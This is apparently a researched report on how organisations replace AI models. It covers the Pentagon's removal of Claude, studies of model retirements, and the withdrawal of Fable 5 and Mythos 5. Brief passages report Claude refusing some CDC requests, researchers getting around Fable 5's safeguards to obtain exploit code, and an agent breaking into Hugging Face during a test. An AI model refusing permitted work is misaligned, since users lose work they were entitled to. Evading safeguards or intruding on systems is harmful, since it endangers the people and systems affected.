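| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
| March 3 | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the two letters |
| March 5 | The Pentagon announces that it has informed the company |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
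| March 19 | Anthropic receives the determination of March 3 |

The six months in Trump's order ended on August 27, and the 180 days in the removal order ended on September 2.

### Conflicting court rulings

Hegseth issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A district court in California suspended one on March 26. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other. Claude therefore remained excluded while both cases continued.

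The final rulings also differed. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the narrower law, section 3252 of Title 10. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a broader 2018 procurement law. The majority read that law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to stop it working, whatever the motive. It found no retaliation because, in its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

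The exclusion stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse argued that the court will probably grant the request, since it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

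The two courts also emphasized different technical facts. The California court found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. A monitor in the government version scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does. The usage restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit focused on updates. The judges wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

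Both descriptions can be true. An owner can prevent a supplier from interfering with an installed model by running the model on its own network, as the Pentagon's partners did. The owner also has to test each new version before installing it, in case the update is harmful. But any supplier that trains its own models could deliver a harmful update, including those that replaced Anthropic. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

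The D.C. Circuit also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every way contractors used Claude. A narrower removal might have kept the model for work that neither restriction affected, such as summarizing logistics reports, but officials would have needed to know where Claude was running and what each installation did. They evidently had no complete list, since the department had to order its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products.

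### Where the military used Claude

Claude reached classified networks in late 2024 through Palantir, a data analytics company with large defense contracts, and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. It was the first language model on those networks and, until early 2026, the only one publicly known to be in use there. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat "on top" of existing software, turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

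Based on that description, Claude should have been easy to remove, because other software did not depend on it to keep running. But Palantir had also built Claude into the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Maven used many prompts and workflows (automated task sequences) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of Maven.

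Pentagon developers also used Claude Code widely. Removing it did not in itself break the programs they had written with it, because finished programs run without the tool that wrote them. But developers lost the tool they would otherwise have used to adapt their software to a new model. Prompts can fail when the model changes, because they depend on how a particular model responds, as with the clause numbers in the city's contract service.

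### Forecasts and outcome

Forecasts in March ranged from almost no time to a year and a half.

| Who, and when | Forecast or report |
|---|---|
| Source close to Palantir, March | Exchanging the models is "simple" |
| IT contractor, March | Recertifying systems that run on Claude could take months |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, March | Certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one |
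| Chief information officer's order, March 6 | At most 180 days |
| Emil Michael, September 10 | About 90 percent moved, Maven "months ago", the rest by the end of September |
| Pentagon to the BBC, early October | Use of Claude has ended |
| BBC's sources, early October | Maven still had Claude as late as the previous week |

Michael gave the 90 percent figure to reporters at a defense industry conference, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The 180 days had run out eight days earlier. He did not explain whether the figure counted systems, users or requests, and these measures could differ greatly if the last tenth consisted of the systems that were hardest to move.

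If the Pentagon's account is right, the whole replacement took about seven months from the February 27 announcement, a month longer than planned. That matches the estimate of the contractor who expected it to take months. Saunders's figure looks too high, but he was describing the certification of a complete new system rather than a new model in an existing system. The source close to Palantir may have been right about the installation alone, which is a small part of the work.

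Accounts of whether Maven had stopped using Claude contradict each other. Michael said in September that all of Maven had moved months before, while the BBC's sources said it was still using Claude around the end of that month. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, backed the Pentagon. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quoted him as saying in October that the model had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. Sankar was well placed to know, but his company earns money from Maven and would not want to report a failure. The BBC's sources were anonymous. Logs of the requests that Maven sends to each model would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published them or let an outside inspector check them.

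In late October 2026, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. The reports they linked as evidence of a struggle to remove Claude date from March, so they add little about the situation in October. Their doubt about quality is harder to dismiss, because an approved substitute may do the job worse than Claude and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

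Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, from xAI, much faster than both. In March, one IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Grok may have improved in the six months between the two remarks, or the two men may have heard from different users. A test like the Navy's comparison of sonar builds would be much better evidence than either remark.

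### Why it took months

Within hours of the February 27 announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on classified networks. But the models still had to pass security reviews there. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

GenAI.mil shows that new models can take months to arrive even when suppliers are willing. When the department launched the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, more than eight months later, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The platform handles only unclassified work, though some of it is sensitive. Approval may not account for the whole wait, since negotiations or technical work may have caused part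 of it.

A second approved model would have removed most of this delay. In September, Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with the supplier. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin said it did not depend on a single model supplier for any of its work and expected "minimal impacts" from the ban. It made this forecast in the first week, and no later account seems to confirm it, but the reasoning is sound.

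Even with a second model approved, someone would have had to adapt the prompts and workflows and retest them. Developers also expected to lose the agents they had built with Claude to search large amounts of data. An agent is a model set up with instructions and tools to carry out a task in several steps. The instructions and tools are ordinary text and software, so developers could in principle have moved some of them to another model, but they would still have had to check whether it used the tools correctly.

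Some of the delay was deliberate. Reuters found Pentagon staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official who thought the change wasteful put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

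Waiting was a reasonable bet for someone who cared only about their own team's work. One court had suspended a designation by the end of March, the department was still using Claude in the war, and switching to another model and back would have doubled the work. Reuters reported that some contractors, who faced the same choice, considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Common interfaces would make it easier to restore Claude later, but also easier to remove it at once, so staff would have less reason to delay.

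Users' habits also slow down a replacement, though less visibly. Operators who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts went badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, worried that this bias would rise for a while after the change. People will watch for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Those who had built the most customized workflows have the most to relearn. Michael's 90 percent leaves out these effects because they begin only once the new model is in place.

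No public account shows how much each of these causes contributed to the seven months. Approval and rebuilding could overlap, and outsiders may not have been able to tell a team waiting for an approved model from one that was stalling. Supplier resistance could have made matters worse, but it was largely absent, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude. An agency that suspects its supplier of sabotage, however, could hardly accept that kind of help.

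### Distrust while the model kept running

The military kept using Claude after the designation, including in the war with Iran. This prevented a gap in service, although some staff who stopped using Claude early went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. It also meant that the military was using a component for intelligence and targeting during combat after the department had formally declared it a security risk.

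The California court treated such behavior as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. It noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. The department also kept pursuing a contract with the company right after the designation. The phase-out, at least, can be read more charitably. If officials feared that Anthropic might one day refuse to support an operation, they could sensibly keep using Claude while preparing to stop, as British phone operators kept Huawei equipment that might be misused later. If they had believed that Anthropic was already tampering with Claude, they should have disconnected it the same day and accepted the loss.

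If the department's only approved model had been compromised in the first days of a war, the department would have had to keep using it or go without one. A ready substitute would have mattered far more then than in the actual dispute, which was over contract terms and involved a model that still worked.

### Several models instead of one

The January 2026 strategy had already ordered modular architectures with fast component replacement. Hegseth signed it seven weeks before he announced the designation, and Claude had been on classified networks for more than a year by then, so the policy came too late to make this removal easier. The dispute gave officials a practical reason to carry out the policy. OpenAI entered classified work early in the year. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google has signed a deal to use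 Gemini in classified work. Michael now wants several models at once, partly because the leading model may change from month to month.

Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch models. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that the infrastructure should work with any supplier's model, even an open-source one from China, with "no politics". The command has dedicated money for AI for the first time this year and is still running pilots. Its approach would protect it if it lost a supplier, but would also make it easier to connect a bad model. The command would need to test any model, Chinese or not, before operators could select it. Novotny did say that his staff check that a model does what they tell it.

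GenAI.mil now gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors a choice of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work. An official told Vincent that the department would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". But the platform's current design limits what staff can do with these models. Another official complained that it has no API, which would let programs send requests to a model. Staff also cannot build agents on it. With a paid Claude subscription at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

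Those limits make GenAI.mil less useful, but they also make a model on it easy to remove. A user who types questions into ChatGPT can type them into Gemini instead. If the department adds an API and agents, as many of its staff want, people will start building workflows around particular models, and the next removal will be harder, more like the one from Maven. The department could limit this by having developers test each important workflow with two models from the beginning, though that would take more money and mean giving up some features.

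Maven also shows that the military can depend on a supplier even where models are replaceable. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military and its allies. Its tools include models from several companies. According to public accounts, Palantir had to replace Claude and rebuild the affected parts. Because Palantir cooperated, the removal did not show whether another company could have done the work without its help. If the Pentagon stopped trusting Palantir, it would have to replace the platform that holds the data and workflows, which would be a much larger job than changing a model.

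### What easy replacement does to suppliers' safety limits

Supporters of the Pentagon's decision think elected leaders and the officials under them, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Michael has said that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made the practical argument that commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do with something essential if its supplier keeps control over its lawful uses.

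The D.C. Circuit's majority took this concern seriously. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The California court's findings weaken this argument as it applies to Anthropic's two restrictions, since a contract clause cannot stop a model during an operation. However, refusals that a supplier has trained into a model can still interrupt one. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using a commercial version rather than the government one, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The court found no sign of malice, but the episode shows why a military user would want to test a model's refusals in advance and have another model available.

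Replaceable models are a good answer to this worry, whoever was right about surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department could have let Anthropic keep its terms, refused to renew the contract and moved its work to a supplier that accepted "all lawful uses". The California court said explicitly that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

The opposing concern is that easy switching makes it hard for any supplier to hold to a safety limit. Anthropic had some bargaining power as long as replacing Claude was slow and expensive, just as switching costs let a supplier charge more. If the Pentagon can change models in a day, a company that refuses a use loses the contract, and the Pentagon goes ahead with another model. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns and would never hold "veto power" over the department.

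A supplier's restrictions are a weak protection for the public if they depend on the customer being unable to switch. The supplier can use the same power to impose bad terms, and the restrictions can disappear once a rival catches up. Still, Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was partly a technical warning from the company that knew the model best. Amodei wrote that the proposed guardrails came from an understanding of Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes". Replacing the supplier freed the Pentagon from the restriction but did not show whether the new models are reliable enough for the work Anthropic had ruled out.

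OpenAI's experience suggests that a replaceable supplier can keep some limits. The company said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It then amended its agreement after a backlash from the public and its own staff, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Scientific American described the amendment as adding the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If suppliers or their employees hold to the same limit, the customer gains little by switching. However, according to Toh and Mullins, the newer agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control than it had under Anthropic's terms.

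The designation put far more pressure on suppliers than the threat of replacement did. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the military, and some cut ties with Anthropic at once. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that 17 former national security officials told the court the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

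The majority answered that the law covers a supplier's power to deny a function, however good its intentions. Under that reading, the department may exclude a company that openly enforces its terms just as it may exclude a saboteur. But a department with a tested substitute has less need for the power to exclude suppliers. It can leave a supplier without showing that the supplier is dangerous, and a company that loses one contract over a safety limit can survive more easily than one that also loses its other customers in the defense industry.

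Limits on AI use that are meant to outlast a change of supplier can't depend on the supplier's contract. In the city's case, a privacy law against compiling files on contractors' owners would bind officials whichever model they used. Congress could pass similar laws for military surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's two restrictions applied only to Claude, so they no longer limited the Pentagon's use of AI once it had moved to other models.

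## What happens to applications when their model is switched off

The Pentagon chose to remove Claude and set its own deadline. A business that rents a model can also lose it when the supplier switches it off. Suppliers usually give some months' notice, but a shutdown in June 2026 came with none. The business's application then gets errors instead of answers until somebody connects another model. The work this takes depends on which parts of the application use a common interface and which work with only one supplier.

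### What the common interfaces cover

Language models from different companies accept much the same input, such as messages, images and descriptions of tools, but each company encodes it differently. For years the nearest thing to a standard was OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which many others copied. In January 2026 OpenAI released Open Responses, a specification based on its newer Responses format. Open Responses' *Specification* defines how a program names a model, sends it messages, offers it tools and receives the results. It is meant to let developers switch between commercial and open-source models without rewriting the code that connects to them, according to InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026). In *Open Responses*, the programmer Willison (2026) called it the standardization effort he had most wanted. He expected it to work with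 almost every existing model, because the gateway company OpenRouter was among the first partners.

Gateways offer much the same convenience, and developers don't have to wait for suppliers to agree. With LiteLLM, for example, a developer switches models by changing one piece of text, such as "anthropic/claude-sonnet-5".

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, does a similar job for tools. A small server program lists what each tool does and what input it needs, and any compatible application can read the list and call the tools. The city could keep its program for looking up inflation figures and offer it to a new model through the same server, but the new model might still ask for the wrong year.

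Engineers have also proposed ways to automate part of the switch. *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026) describes extensions to the Responses format for spreading requests among several suppliers. The extensions also cover failover, which sends requests elsewhere when a supplier stops answering, and capability negotiation, which lets software find out what a model supports before using it. The document is an informational draft rather than a standard.

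### What stays tied to one supplier

Suppose the city has fine-tuned its rented model, or trained it further, on 5,000 answers that the reviewers approved. The adjusted weights usually stay on the supplier's servers, and they work only with the base model they came from. The city can keep the answers and use them to fine-tune a new model, but it then has to test that model from the beginning.

The search index may depend on a supplier too. Many indexes use an embedding model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert each question the same way and return the passages whose numbers are closest. Different embedding models assign the numbers differently, so an index cannot compare a question encoded by one model with passages encoded by another, even if the lists are equally long. If the supplier retires the embedding model, the city must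 encode every contract again. The city can change the language model that writes the answers without changing the index, because that model receives the passages as ordinary text.

The supplier may also store conversations. An application can send the whole conversation with each request, or, as skills.sh's *Open Responses* describes, it can send only an identifier for the last answer and let the supplier's server reconstruct the rest. The second method is convenient, but it fails if the city changes suppliers, because the new supplier's server has no record of that identifier. An employee halfway through a conversation about cleaning contracts would have to start again unless the city had kept its own copy.

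Finally, models accept different settings. Suppose the city's old model is switched off and an engineer replaces its name in the code with its successor's. The request still contains two settings that the old model accepted but the new one may not.

| Setting in the request | What it did | What the new model does with it |
|---|---|---|
| max_tokens = 800 | Limited the length of the answer | Rejects it, because the setting has a new name |
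| temperature = 0 | Kept answers to the same question similar | Rejects any value except its default |

The service still returns an error, even though the engineer typed the new name correctly. Removing both settings makes it work again, but answers may now be longer, and two employees who ask the same question may get different answers. The engineer could restore a length limit under its new name. But if the new model's hidden reasoning counts toward that limit, the model may use all 800 tokens (pieces of words) before it writes any answer.

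An error at least alerts the engineer, but some interfaces that imitate another supplier's format accept settings they do not support and ignore them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which explains how to call Claude from programs written for OpenAI, warns that most unsupported fields are "silently ignored". The interface also merges standing instructions from different points in a conversation. If the city's program had added an instruction halfway through to use only the 2026 contracts, Claude would no longer receive that instruction's original position. Anthropic recommends the interface mainly for testing and comparing models, and does not consider it ready for most production use. Parallel's *Important OpenAI Compatibility Limitations* lists temperature and the length limit among the settings its service ignores.

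### How developers respond to retirement

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, September 2026) examines what developers do with that time, using data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The study covers models and services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

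Kim searched for commits (saved sets of changes to a program, each with a short message describing them) that mentioned a retired model together with words such as "migrate" or "shutdown". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects, dating from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched them to the suppliers' official dates and discarded those that moved a project to the retired model instead of away from it. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models the supplier had already switched off.

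Keyword searches make mistakes, so two researchers from Kim's group independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely and judged only 62 percent to be genuine migrations. The others included updates to lists of models and unrelated changes that mentioned a model. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them. Correcting for this raised the share of late migrations from 72 to an estimated 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84 percent.

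A late commit does not always mean a broken service. Kim writes in the abstract that these applications had already started failing, but the two readers classed only 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45 percent were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14 percent were tidying up. Some of the applications were probably not in use, and some developers may have left the failure out of the commit message. If the sample is typical, about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs made after the model was switched off, which is still a poor record given that the date was published.

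The repairs were also slow. Only 9 percent of the late changes came within a week of the shutdown, and 55 percent within three months. Some applications had fallbacks that hid the failure from their owners. Programmers often add these to keep a service running. In about 8 percent of genuine migrations, the program had caught the error and carried on, for example by showing an apology as if the model had written it or, in one program for identifying dog breeds, by answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

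Some developers first learned of a model's retirement from an error message. Suppliers email their warnings to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has since left. Kim suggests that suppliers also put the warning in the model's responses, so that it reaches the running application.

### Whether longer notice helps

Developers tended to migrate earlier when they had more notice, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Kim's estimate implies that doubling the notice period would cut the odds of a late migration by a little over 60 percent. For example, if 89 percent of developers migrate late with 60 days' notice, about 76 percent would do so with 120 days.

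Grouping the individual retirements shows how much of this depends on one case. These shares are from before the correction for false matches.

| Notice | What the supplier retired | Share of migrations that were late |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | Six Claude models | 79 to 98 percent |
| 179 to 234 days | Five OpenAI models or model families | 59 to 97 percent |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14 percent |

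The Assistants API was a service for building applications, and leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name. Kim acknowledges that developers may have started early because they expected more work. Excluding the Assistants API, the difference between two months' notice and six is fairly modest. OpenAI gave six months' notice for one of its vision models, and 97 percent of the migrations still came late.

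The firmness of the shutdown date may matter too. Google published an earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model, and later moved the actual shutdown from March 31 to June 1, 2026. Developers left at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July, with no rush before or after either date. But after three of Anthropic's retirements on about 60 days' notice, weekly commits rose to 25 times their usual level. Kim could not tell whether Google stopped serving the model gradually or whether fewer projects depended on it.

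### What the changes involved

In 94 percent of the migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name into the program. The other 6 percent changed only configuration or documentation files. The name usually appeared in one file, but in about a quarter of cases developers had to change it in three or more.

The size of the change depended mostly on what the application did with the model.

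| Kind of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The city's service would fall between the second and third rows, because it both searches documents and uses tools. The last row covers only 62 commits. Among the migrations the two readers confirmed, prompt-only applications still needed about 7 added lines, and the other three kinds needed 224 to 411. The gap between simple and complicated applications is therefore well supported, but the order among the complicated ones is less certain. Lines of code also don't measure time spent on testing.

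The study's most important result for modular design is that having a gateway seems to have made almost no difference to whether projects migrated in time. Only 3 percent of the migrations took place in projects that already sent their requests through a gateway or something similar, and 70 percent of those were late, compared with 72 percent in projects without one. A gateway makes it easier to connect another model, but somebody still has to notice the announcement and choose a substitute.

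Kim also concludes that an existing gateway makes the change smaller, but the figures do not clearly support this. Projects with a gateway added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects without one. The comparison is biased against gateways, because simple applications rarely have them and need only small changes anyway. A fair test would compare projects of similar complexity.

Developers added a gateway during 4 percent of the migrations. Adding one took a median of 164 lines. Projects did no better if they were popular or had already been through a model retirement. In 85 projects that lost two or more models, 73 percent of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, though the subsequent migrations came sooner after the shutdown.

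Few developers recorded any testing. About 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, a fixed set of tests that shows whether a change has made something worse. About 11 percent of the commits added at least one line that checked results. Other developers may have tested the new model without recording it, but most of these projects show no sign of the revalidation that took up three of the city's four months.

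Only about 8 percent of the migrations that named a new model went to a different supplier. Another 16 percent added a second supplier and kept the first, while most moved to a newer model from the same supplier. This fits the Menlo Ventures survey, in which teams upgraded far more often than they switched suppliers. Because so few migrations changed suppliers, the study contains little evidence about what happens when an owner no longer trusts a supplier and has to leave it. Such a change may need more work on prompts, which developers edited in only 8 percent of the commits.

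The data come from public repositories, so they may not represent companies that keep their code private and employ people to watch for model retirements. The search also missed developers who changed models without naming the old one and those who abandoned their applications. It ended before October 23, 2026, the date OpenAI had set for switching off six older models.

Kim recommends an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the suppliers' retirement dates and raises an error before those dates. This would cost much less than a gateway and addresses the more likely cause of delay. However, such checks often run only when a developer changes the code, so they could miss applications that nobody is working on.

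### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that made it withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Checking retirement dates would not have helped in this case. The two models share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

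Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

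| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the letter |
| June 12, about 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

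IsDown's copy of the status page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the time of the public notice. Customers therefore learned of the suspension about three and a half hours after Anthropic received the order, and they had no access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

The government and the company gave different reasons for the order. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later identified the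 source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Both accounts may be accurate, since a way around the safeguards would matter more if foreign intelligence services could use it. It is doubtful that this workaround justified switching off the model. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code. The company stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

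The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries but applied to nearly all foreigners, and that it did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It also questioned whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

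### How users coped

Most users could go back to the model they had been using the week before. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day and told customers that other Claude models still worked. Prompts and checks built around those models would have needed little or no change. A customer who had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have found switching much harder, especially if Anthropic had retired the previous model in the meantime.

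GitLab's *Duo* (2026) incident report describes a chat assistant for software developers that still offered Fable 5 after Anthropic had suspended it, although GitLab had its own gateway. Everyone who selected the model got an error. GitLab's engineers had to write and deploy a fix that removed Fable 5 from the assistant and the gateway. The gateway offered other models but did not redirect requests to them, so users had to choose another model themselves.

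Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, says that Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, automatically moved every customer's agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, with no downtime and no changes to their code. The post is partly an advertisement, and it does not compare the agents' work before and after the move. Cosmic's system looks for a substitute from the same supplier. That suited a ban on two models, but it would not help a customer who distrusted Anthropic, and it would not have helped anyone if the ban had covered every Claude model.

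Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the US government, claiming that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". The model had been publicly available for only three days, so it is hard to see how a whole platform could already have depended on it, though a new company might have planned its product around what Fable 5 could do.

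The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious for the few organizations that had it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back US allies' cyber defenses. These users had chosen Mythos 5 because it could find vulnerabilities that other models missed, so no substitute would have done the same job.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had added to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Customers who switched back on July 1 therefore had reason to retest their applications, even though the model's name was the same. Cosmic left its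 customers' agents on Opus 4.8 until the customers chose to switch back.

In LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026), practitioners advised companies to keep prompts, tools, memory and tests outside the model. Robert Keus, whose company runs only open-source models, also recommended using open-source models. He has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound for this danger. If the city had a copy of a model on its own computers, a supplier could not end its access by switching off a server. The city would still have to check for itself whether the model was trustworthy.

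### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want the government to have a clearer power to order shutdowns. On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), to amend the Homeland Security Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), cites the June withdrawal as a reason for the bill, because the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

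The bill might not have applied to Fable 5. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model released three days earlier has no earnings from the previous year, unless regulators treat it as a new version of an older system. The sponsors also cited a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models, but the break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing.

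Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the bill raises the same concern about continuity as the June order for businesses that use these models. A graduated response, starting with a slowdown, could give them some time to switch to another model. But the sponsors' summary mentions no duty to warn customers or provide a substitute.

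## What changes when one language model takes over from another

When the June order made Fable 5 unavailable, Cosmic's customers kept their agents running on Opus 4.8 without changing any code. But an agent may do its job differently after such a switch, because an interface fixes only the form of a model's output. The surrounding software also comes to depend on how the model behaves.

Suppose the city lets employees search its contract database in plain English. The city prompts a language model to turn each question into filters and to write column names with underscores instead of spaces, to match columns such as Service_Type. An employee asks for window cleaning contracts that started after 2024.

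| Model | Filters it returns | Contracts found |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Service_Type = 'window cleaning', Start_Year > 2024 | 12 |
| New | Service_Type = 'window_cleaning', Start_Year > 2024 | 0 |

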